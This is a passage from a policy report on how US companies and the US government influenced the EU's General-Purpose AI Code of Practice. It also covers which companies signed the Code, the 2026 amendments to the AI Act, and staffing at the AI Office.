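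| Set security goals instead of detailed controls | Joint paper | Mostly met between March and July |
| Delete the measures on protecting model weights | Joint paper | Refused, but companies may use equivalent measures |
| Check compliance with the Framework once a year, if at all | Joint paper | Annual check adopted by July |
| Allow more flexible testing during training | Joint paper | Met by July |
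| Repeat evaluations only after material changes | Joint paper | Partly met, with six-monthly updates for the most capable models unless unchanged |
| Drop the separate assessment before release | Joint paper | Refused |
| Make external assessment optional | Joint paper, Google | Refused, though the final text covers only model evaluations and allows exceptions |
| Restrict outside evaluators' access and let companies control publication | Joint paper | Refused for research after release |

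The companies got more freedom in how they comply and have to publish less, but they were less successful in keeping outsiders away from their models. The final text goes further on access after release than the draft that the providers had called a red line. This was a clear defeat for the companies, although they could probably provide much of this access without letting the weights leave their servers, which would answer part of their security concern.

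None of these papers objects to the whistleblower commitment, which the drafters reduced in March and again in July. Someone may have raised it at a provider workshop, where other participants couldn't hear the discussion. The drafters may also have shortened it on their own initiative while streamlining the Code as a whole.

The papers cover the second draft, so they contain little about what providers wanted changed after March. Google's register entry listed no later paper on the Code by 11 July. But the February request for outcome-based security closely matches the later change to the security clause. The providers also objected to future requirements for confidential computing, which the final text made conditional.

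Reactions to the final text fit this mixed result. De Champris acknowledged that the safety and security measures were more streamlined but still called the Code too prescriptive, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The German digital association Bitkom found the Code simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts but expected risk assessment to remain difficult, according to its *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025). Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google said the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". The remaining complaints in Google's own statement were about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets.

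### The value of a signature

The Code is voluntary, so a company could threaten not to sign it. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. About a week later, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not add to companies' burden.

The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet stressed that it was important for companies to sign. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures, and that the Commission would therefore offer them enough to get them to sign. This was the participant's interpretation, but a Commission that wanted to present the Code as a success had reason to avoid a text that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all rejected.

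The Commission also had alternatives. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that it should not measure success by signatures, because the Act binds companies that refuse to sign. The Commission could also approve the Code and give it general validity without the companies' agreement. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission adviser, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society. Their argument about the companies' duties is legally sound, but a regulator with few technical staff would have found it harder to supervise companies that each chose their own way to comply.

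Kaplan also said publicly that the Trump administration was prepared to defend US technology companies, and that Meta would take its complaints to Washington and "make sure that they understand what we experience". The US Mission wrote its letter about two months later. No published document shows that Meta or any other company requested the letter.

### The lawmakers' two letters

In late March, several current and former members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen about the Code's third draft. Meyer dates the letter to 25 March, while Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* places it a few days earlier and counts seven members. The members objected that the draft presented assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy as voluntary. They argued that Parliament and the governments had agreed that the most advanced developers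 must assess and mitigate these risks. They called using a Code to narrow the law "dangerous, undemocratic" and legally uncertain.

Brando Benifei, the first signatory, believed that pressure from the United States was contributing to the changes. He warned that concessions would not satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". But he did not cite a specific American request, and the letter was mainly about the meaning of the Act.

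He and other negotiators also met the drafters, and he left the meeting optimistic. The final text gave them part of what they wanted. Discrimination and threats to democratic processes did not return to the compulsory list, but companies must now consider them when they identify further risks. The third draft had offered them for "potential consideration". This change, made after March, made the Code stricter while the US government and companies were asking for the opposite. Benifei later said that the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

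Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak sent the second letter to the Commission in July, when the final Code appeared. They complained about late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also asked how the process could be fair if the Commission had not consulted Parliament on these changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

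The word "reportedly" suggests that the lawmakers were relying on other people's accounts. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar allegation in an opinion piece on 30 June, ten days before publication. They wrote that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, but did not name a source. The two accounts may come from the same people, so they support each other only to a limited extent.

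If the allegation is true, it is more serious than the complaints about the earlier workshops. Most participants had last commented on the third draft, before the end of March. Providers with the near-final text could have objected to particular words when everyone else could no longer reply or see from public drafts how the text was changing. Benifei said in July that providers had obtained "important concessions", though he was arguing that this left them no excuse for not following the Code.

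### The order of events

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Comments on the second draft close |
| February | Meta says it will not sign the current draft, and Google sends its own papers and the providers' joint paper to Berlin |
| 11 March | The drafters publish the third draft |
| Late March | Lawmakers who negotiated the Act object to the third draft |
| 30 March | Comments on the third draft close |
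| April, exact date unknown | The US Mission sends its letter |
| 25 and 26 April | MLex and Bloomberg report the letter |
| 30 April | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl publish their investigation |
| 2 May | The deadline for the final Code passes |
| 30 June | Nemitz and Oueslati allege that US companies have exclusive access to the text |
| 10 July | The Commission publishes the final Code, and lawmakers complain about late cuts |

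Before the US Mission sent its letter, the drafters had already dropped the performance indicators and demoted discrimination, two changes companies had requested in early 2025. The later cuts, including the removal of the SL3 security minimum, came after the letter or at about the same time. But providers had already asked the drafters for more flexible security rules in February.

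## Which companies signed the code and which refused

In April 2025 the US government asked the EU not to adopt the Code as it then stood. The final text came out on 10 July, and by 1 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

### The list of signatories

The Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before their duties began, but set no deadline. Its public list doesn't include signing dates, so the table uses dates from the companies' own announcements where available.

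| Company | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | By 11 July 2025 | Signed the whole Code |
| OpenAI | 11 July 2025 | Signed the whole Code |
| Meta | 18 July 2025 | Refused |
| Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | Signed the whole Code |
| Google | 30 July 2025 | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI | 31 July 2025 | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Amazon and Microsoft | On the first public list, 1 August 2025 | Signed the whole Code |

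Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on that first list. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories by April 2026 and 21 on 9 September 2026, after eight small companies disappeared from the list and one joined. None of the eight was a leading developer. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's page does not explain the departures. Besides the six in the table, the remaining signatories are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

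The total is a weak indicator of frontier safety, because the safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. All the large American developers in the table except Meta have signed that chapter.

### Why Meta and xAI objected

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal on LinkedIn in July. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kaplan had promised in February to take Meta's complaints to Washington. His July post also appealed to European industry by citing a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Siemens, SAP and Airbus, that asked the Commission to "stop the clock", according to TipRanks, which reproduces more of the post.

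Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit, because the Code asks for several things that Article 55 does not mention. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the final text that the Code creates no new obligations, which is true in the sense that no company has to sign it. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that does not sign still has to meet Article 55, with less guidance on what the AI Office will accept.

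xAI objected to different parts of the Code. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On the systemic-risk duties, it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

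### What signing buys

Signing the Code gives a company a known way to show that it complies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on the day Meta refused to sign, the AI Office concentrates on checking whether signatories do what the Code requires, so they don't have to argue from first principles that their tests or security are adequate. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter.

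Signatories also got more lenient treatment in the first year. Until August 2026, the AI Office would work closely with them so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delays. The European Commission promised that if they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On a separate page about signing, the Commission wrote more cautiously that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments, and gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of something that takes time.

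This leniency was less valuable than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. The Commission also offered some cooperation to companies that had not signed. It said in its guidelines that it would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to developers in general, and it encouraged them to talk to the AI Office while they were still training their models. The main practical gain for signatories was probably help in avoiding delays, since a frontier developer may release several models a year.

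Signing the Code may also reduce a fine, although the guidelines are worded more cautiously on this than the Act. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat Code commitments that a company has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A developer that signed the Code and then left its model weights poorly protected could therefore expect little credit for signing.

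Finally, signatories have a say in how the Code develops. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. Many of the Code's requirements depend on words such as "adequate" and "similarly safe", so signatories could benefit from discussing what those words mean.

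### What a company outside the Code must show

A developer that has not signed must tell the AI Office what it does to comply and explain why that is enough. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. For example, where the safety and security chapter calls for independent evaluators before release, Meta might describe tests by an internal team and argue that they are just as reliable.

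The Code would then be the standard of comparison even for a company that had rejected it. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and they include a gap analysis only as an example of how to explain compliance. Meta could defend its methods in another way. It also has not promised to follow any particular measure in the Code, such as the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It would still have to report a breach without undue delay, but it could argue about how many days that allows.

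Besides the extra requests for information, companies that haven't signed the Code may face more requests for access to their models, at any point in a model's life, so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission sensibly reasons that it knows less about how these companies comply. But the added requests also make refusing to sign more burdensome, particularly for a company that releases models often.

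When the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and could still sell its models in the EU. But companies that refused were still subject to rules, and had to defend their own methods to a regulator that had announced it would ask them more questions.

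### Why most American developers signed

The companies may have signed because the final text had become acceptable, because it matched what they already did, or because the European market was worth the cost of complying.

Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* supports the view that the text had improved. In it, the company thanked the EU for the chance to comment and said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. Google still had complaints about copyright, approvals and trade secrets, but it signed all three chapters, including the copyright chapter that xAI refused the next day.

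No large developer did the opposite of xAI by rejecting only the safety and security chapter. The companies that signed the full code evidently found the chapter tolerable, even though it was stricter than the December draft on the decision to release a model and on researchers' access. It is less clear whether they would have refused the March draft. If the drafters made cuts after March to win signatures, they did not win Meta's, although Meta had been the most open about threatening not to sign.

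OpenAI announced one day after the code's publication that it would sign, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This was quick for a commitment to a long technical text. The speed fits the allegation that leading providers saw the final draft early, but OpenAI had also followed the drafting for months and could have mostly decided before July. It made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the current version, which protected it against late changes.

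OpenAI's main explanation for signing was that the Code resembled its existing practice. It wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency measures" it had already introduced. It named its system cards, its network of outside testers, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023 for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic similarly wrote that the Code's compulsory Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy".

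Companies like to say they already follow new rules, so these statements need some independent support. Stelling and colleagues provide it by identifying passages in the companies' public documents that are relevant to the third draft's measures. But existing practice did not cover everything. Publishing a system card is much less demanding than reporting a death to a regulator within ten days or giving outside researchers a version of the model with few safeguards.

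The European market mattered too. In one announcement, OpenAI described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It also said it had applied to join consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" and wanted to work with European governments. Publicly refusing to sign the EU's safety code would have made that cooperation awkward from the start.

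However, a company does not have to sign the Code to sell in the EU. The size of the market explains why a developer would comply with the Act, but not why it would choose the Code over another way of complying. A developer would sign only if the extra benefits outweighed the extra commitments. They probably do for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, whose business and government customers may want reassurance about the models they buy. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to gain from that reassurance. This could explain why Meta refused to sign, though neither Meta nor the signatories described their decisions in these terms.

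The leading developers already did much of what the Code required, and signing made their dealings with the AI Office easier. Together, these reasons explain who signed better than changes to the text alone. Earlier cuts to the text, several of them requested by American companies, also made signing easier. The signatures show that most of these companies did not share the US government's wish to stop the Code, but they are not evidence that American lobbying failed, because a company that has won some of the changes it wanted has more reason to sign.

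### Meta's new models in 2026

Refusing to sign had little effect on Meta at first, because the models it had already released had until August 2027 to comply. It released new models in 2026: Muse Spark in April, Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and Muse Wonder on 12 October. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, but it published no benchmarks to support this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

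When Meta released Muse Wonder, it did not say whether it would publish the model's weights. Constantin writes that this decision determines the company's obligations under the Act. But it makes little difference if the model carries systemic risk, because the open-source exemption then no longer applies, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A model that really matched the leading ones would almost certainly have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law would presume that it carries systemic risk.

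Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* on 30 July that Meta still had not signed the Code, when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin. Meta was also missing from the Commission's September list. In July 2026 it did sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signing as a continuation of the company's existing work on labels. That code does not cover testing models for dangerous capabilities, but Meta's signature shows that the company does not reject every EU code on principle.

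Meta has also accepted some outside scrutiny in the United States by joining a voluntary White House accord. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring its own auditor is easier for a company to accept than giving independent researchers free access, but this commitment would still make it harder for Meta to tell the AI Office that it can't open its models to outsiders at all.

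### Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and the other major Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Like Meta, they must meet the Act's duties if they offer their models in the EU. In practice, the AI Office has less influence over a company with little business in Europe, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Some of the burden may then fall on European companies. Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to count as the provider of the new version takes on the systemic-risk duties. A German firm that extensively retrained a downloaded Chinese model could therefore have to notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, even if the original developer had never dealt with the AI Office.

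## The enforcement timetable and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act

By the time companies were deciding whether to sign the Code, the US government had reportedly asked the EU to pause the whole Act, and many European companies and politicians wanted a delay too. The EU postponed large parts of the Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models (including the systemic-risk duties) or the Commission's power to enforce them.

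| Rule | Original date | Actual or current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Ten weeks |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's enforcement powers over these models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Compliance by models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |
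| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months |

Because the Code was late, developers had 23 days instead of three months to prepare before their duties began. This was the best practical argument for postponing the duties. The Commission kept the start date but was lenient towards signatories in the first year.

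The Commission also had to adopt rules on how it would evaluate models and run cases that could end in a fine. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That was eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, too short a gap to have mattered. The rules cover access to models, the choice of outside experts, companies' right to reply and time limits for bringing cases.

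### Who wanted a pause

On 3 July 2025, European companies published the letter that Meta's Joel Kaplan later cited when he refused to sign the Code. The signatories, who included the chief executives of ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. The pause would have delayed the systemic-risk duties until August 2027, but the Commission ruled it out on 4 July. Mistral signed the Code about a week later, so its support for the letter does not show that it could not comply.

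The governments that asked for a delay were mostly concerned with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause and complained that the Act would take effect without common standards. He spoke of the Act as a whole, but the missing standards were those for high-risk systems. On 18 November 2025, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Two years earlier, they had tried to keep binding duties for models out of the Act.

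Mario Draghi also narrowed his position. His 2024 report on competitiveness argued that Europe had too many overlapping technology laws, citing as one example the extra duties for general-purpose models above the compute threshold. This European criticism of the systemic-risk tier predated Trump's re-election. But in September 2025, Draghi called for a pause only to the high-risk rules, until their drawbacks were better understood. He said the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified what model developers had to do.

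US companies and their associations were less selective. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes several of their submissions. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act while it made "meaningful reforms". CCIA wanted to delay implementation until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or technical standards were available. Because CCIA included codes of practice, its request went beyond the high-risk rules. Applied to the Code, the 12-month delay would have moved the duties for general-purpose models to July 2026 at the earliest. DigitalEurope, which represents European companies as well as the largest American ones, asked to delay only the high-risk rules, until at least 12 months after the standards were published.

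The EU therefore refused every request to suspend the systemic-risk duties, whether from the US government, Meta, CCIA or the European chief executives. It granted the narrower request, which Draghi and the French and German governments also supported.

### From the leaked draft to the final law

In early November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a leaked draft of the AI Omnibus (carried by the Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech*, 2025). The Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI. It also wanted to delay fines for breaches of the Act's transparency rules until August 2027.

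According to the report, providers of generative AI already on the market could also get a one-year pause "from the laws". This pause probably applied to the duty to mark AI-generated content, not to the whole Act or to testing models for dangerous capabilities. The leaked draft's explanation was that providers needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market", and the same phrase appears in the final law as the reason for postponing only the marking duty.

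The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The rules could have started once this support was ready, and would have started by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The Commission noted that the duties for general-purpose models already applied and did not propose to suspend them.

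Parliament and the Council were expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the rules for AI in regulated products delayed the agreement, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Critics said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

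The deal was stricter than the Commission's proposal in several respects. Companies that consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in a public EU database, a duty the Commission had wanted to delete. They may use sensitive personal data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes both changes as returns to earlier requirements. The leaked draft delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content by a year, the proposal by six months, and the final law by four months. The postponement of fines for breaching the transparency rules was dropped.

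The negotiators also replaced the flexible start of the high-risk rules with fixed dates and left AI in machinery mostly to the EU's machinery law. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

The postponement will have a lasting effect on some products. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly or if public authorities use it. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in November 2027 and continue to sell new copies of the same design for years without meeting the high-risk rules. Older general-purpose models have no such exemption and must all comply by August 2027.

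### What the Omnibus changed for general-purpose models

None of the 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act changes the compute threshold, the duty to notify the Commission or the systemic-risk duties. They also leave intact the Commission's powers to investigate model providers and the article on fining them. The changes that do affect general-purpose models, or products built on them, are these:

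| Article | Change |
|---|---|
| 4a(2) | Providers of any AI model or system may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias |
| 5 | From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against this |
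| 25(4) and 99(4) | The duty of suppliers to agree in writing what information and access they will give the maker of a high-risk system now expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and a breach can lead to a fine |
| 50(7) | The Commission can no longer formally approve codes on marking AI-generated content, but it can write common rules if a code is inadequate |
| 56(6) | The Commission can no longer give a code for general-purpose models "general validity" |
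| 57(3a) | The AI Office may set up an EU-wide sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems, for the systems it oversees |
| 64(3) | The AI Office must receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure |
| 75 to 75d | The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of many systems built on a provider's own model, with new powers to investigate them |
| 111(4) | Generative systems already on the market get until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |

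Of the 2026 amendments, the change to Article 56(6) comes closest to affecting the systemic-risk duties. The original Act allowed the Commission to give the Code general validity, which Nemitz and Oueslati had recommended as an alternative to seeking signatures. The legislators removed this option, reasoning that codes did not need formal approval because they have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission can no longer use this power to extend the Code to Meta and other companies that have not signed it.

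This amendment weakens enforcement only slightly, because the Commission had chosen to assess the Code's adequacy instead and can still write common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for matches between the Omnibus and companies' requests, but they do not connect this amendment to any lobbying paper.

Article 4a is the clearest match between an American request and a change for general-purpose models. Google had asked to be allowed to use sensitive data to correct bias in "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, wanted the same. The final law allows this under strict conditions. The change may matter for privacy, but it does not reduce developers' obligations on cyber attacks, weapons or loss of control.

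### The AI Office's wider role

The most important change in the Omnibus for frontier developers gives the AI Office more power over AI systems. These are the products people use, such as ChatGPT, as opposed to the models inside them, such as GPT.

In its original form, the European Union's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it did not make these powers exclusive. A company could also fall outside them by having one subsidiary develop the model and another the system, since the two would count as different providers. The new text closes this gap by covering providers in the same corporate group. It also gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

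National authorities continue to supervise some of these systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure and those used by courts, police, border authorities or financial institutions. They also remain responsible for products that other companies build on a frontier model. If a German start-up builds hiring software on GPT, for example, a German authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model.

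For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can now:

- inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- order the company to give access to a system, explain how it works and preserve data;
- charge the company for the cost of investigating it if it has broken the rules;
- impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply with certain orders.

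The Commission has no comparable power to inspect premises under the articles on general-purpose models. But an inspection of a chatbot may uncover documents about the model behind it, and the law lets the AI Office use information from such investigations for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which could help it enforce Article 55. The benefit is limited, though, because a Californian developer probably keeps its most important records in California.

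The AI Office must also publish its decisions on these systems, including the company's name and any penalty. This would make enforcement easier for outsiders to follow than the confidential exchanges over Model Reports.

Centralised enforcement has a disadvantage if American pressure deters the Commission from acting. Suppose a chatbot breaks the Act's transparency rules and the Commission does not want a dispute with Washington. Under national supervision, an authority in Dublin or Madrid could open its own case. Now it can only ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. Having to explain itself makes inaction more awkward, but the decision belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

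The Commission estimated that the new responsibilities would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. If it does not hire the other 38, supervising chatbots could take staff away from supervising the models themselves.

### How much of the Omnibus came from American pressure

The strongest evidence of US government influence is a remark by an unnamed senior EU official in the Financial Times report. The official said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington over possible changes to the AI Act and other technology laws while it worked on simplifying them. If this is accurate, the US government went beyond public criticism and discussed the amendments with the EU before the Commission proposed them.

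But "engaging" could mean anything from listening to complaints to negotiating the text. The official did not say which changes the Americans wanted or whether the EU made any at their request. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act in face of US*, 2025). The same Financial Times article also mentions pressure from European groups, and Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) notes complaints from industries as varied as banking and energy. None of the accounts identifies an amendment that only the US government had asked for.

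In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to trace companies' influence more directly by comparing the Commission's proposals with papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their trade associations. On the AI Act, they found matches on the delay to the high-risk rules, the registration of exempt systems and the use of sensitive data. They concluded that a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and Big Tech had "clearly paid off".

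Their comparison shows that American companies asked the Commission for many of the changes. It does not show that the Commission made the changes for that reason, especially the high-risk delay, which France, Germany and Draghi also wanted. DigitalEurope, whose paper was one of the closest matches on the delay, represented European members too. In their analysis of data protection, the two groups themselves attribute one change mainly to the insurance industry. The negotiators also eventually restored the registration duty, which the groups had used as an example, although companies now have to enter less information.

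The Commission gave other reasons, saying that the standards for high-risk systems were late, that many countries had not yet appointed their authorities and the bodies that check products, and that companies would face higher costs if the rules applied anyway. It also presented the Omnibus as part of a wider programme to make Europe more competitive by reducing regulatory burdens. Before proposing it, the Commission received 718 responses to consultations in the spring of 2025 and another 513 that autumn, and discussed simplification with the member states in June and September.

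Parts of this explanation are open to criticism. The Commission did not do an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. But delaying rules on hiring and credit decisions by more than a year is not just a technical change, and the Commission could have compared shorter delays. It estimated the proposal's total savings at €297 million to €433 million, a modest amount for an economy the size of the EU's.

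Even so, the lack of standards explains the pattern of delays better than American pressure does. The standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code from July 2025, and their duties went ahead. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington and the largest US developers, it would have had good reason to ease the duties that fall mostly on those developers. It could still have seen the high-risk delay as an easy concession, since American companies sell high-risk systems too. The talks with Washington may therefore have made the delay easier to propose, but European demands and the missing standards were enough to cause it.

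### The joint statement of August 2025

The EU and the United States were also negotiating over trade when the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Less than a week earlier, in late July 2025, Trump and von der Leyen had announced the outline of a tariff deal at Turnberry in Scotland. The two sides published the details on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025).

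The statement does not mention the AI Act, general-purpose models or the Code. It refers to AI only in the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Its section on digital trade commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific measures are the EU's promise not to charge network usage fees and both sides' promise not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

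It does name other European laws. The EU promised to work on American concerns about its deforestation law and carbon border charge, and to propose changes to the civil liability rules in its corporate supply chain law. The AI Act's absence is more significant because the negotiators were willing to put concessions on other EU regulation in writing. A private understanding about the Act is possible, but no public document shows one, and the systemic-risk duties had already started on time.

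The phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers" is undefined, so the US government could later argue that it covers a fine or a request for access to a model. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer August 2025 US EU Joint Statement Trade* (2025) points out that the framework is not binding, so the statement would give that argument political weight but no legal force.

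## Staffing and technical capacity of the AI Office

The systemic-risk duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule, but the Commission can make little use of those powers without staff who understand how developers build and test frontier models. The AI Office has been short of such staff since it opened in June 2024, seven months before Trump returned to the White House.

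### Staff numbers from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It took well over a year to reach that number. In December 2024 Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the liability directive, counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125 in September 2025, with 35 more hires planned by the end of the year.

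The best official figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. After news about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She replied, some time before August 2026, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

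"Most" of 40 could mean anywhere from 21 to 39 people, and a background in network security does not necessarily include experience testing language models. The rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting AI research and innovation. A separate compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions.

### Which unit has 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July 2026 that the AI Office's "evaluation unit" had 36 staff. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Politico counted 37 officials in unit A3, which is one of the Office's six units and oversees the most advanced models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that about 35 people supervised the most powerful models, while a Commission official put the whole Office at about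 145.

The figure of 36 is therefore almost certainly a count of A3, the AI safety unit. It leaves out the compliance unit and the national authorities, so it is wrong to say that 36 people enforce the whole AI Act. The count may have originated with the think tanks campaigning for more staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) gives the same number in its account of an open letter in which eight of them asked for 160 staff by 2030. Departures or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain the small gap between 36 and Virkkunen's "over 40".

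Fortune (2026), however, reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. That figure matches the number of new posts the Commission had said it needed for its wider role under the AI Omnibus, so it may not be an estimate of A3's staff. If these are the same posts, many of the new staff will supervise chatbots and other products rather than read Model Reports.

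### The UK AI Security Institute

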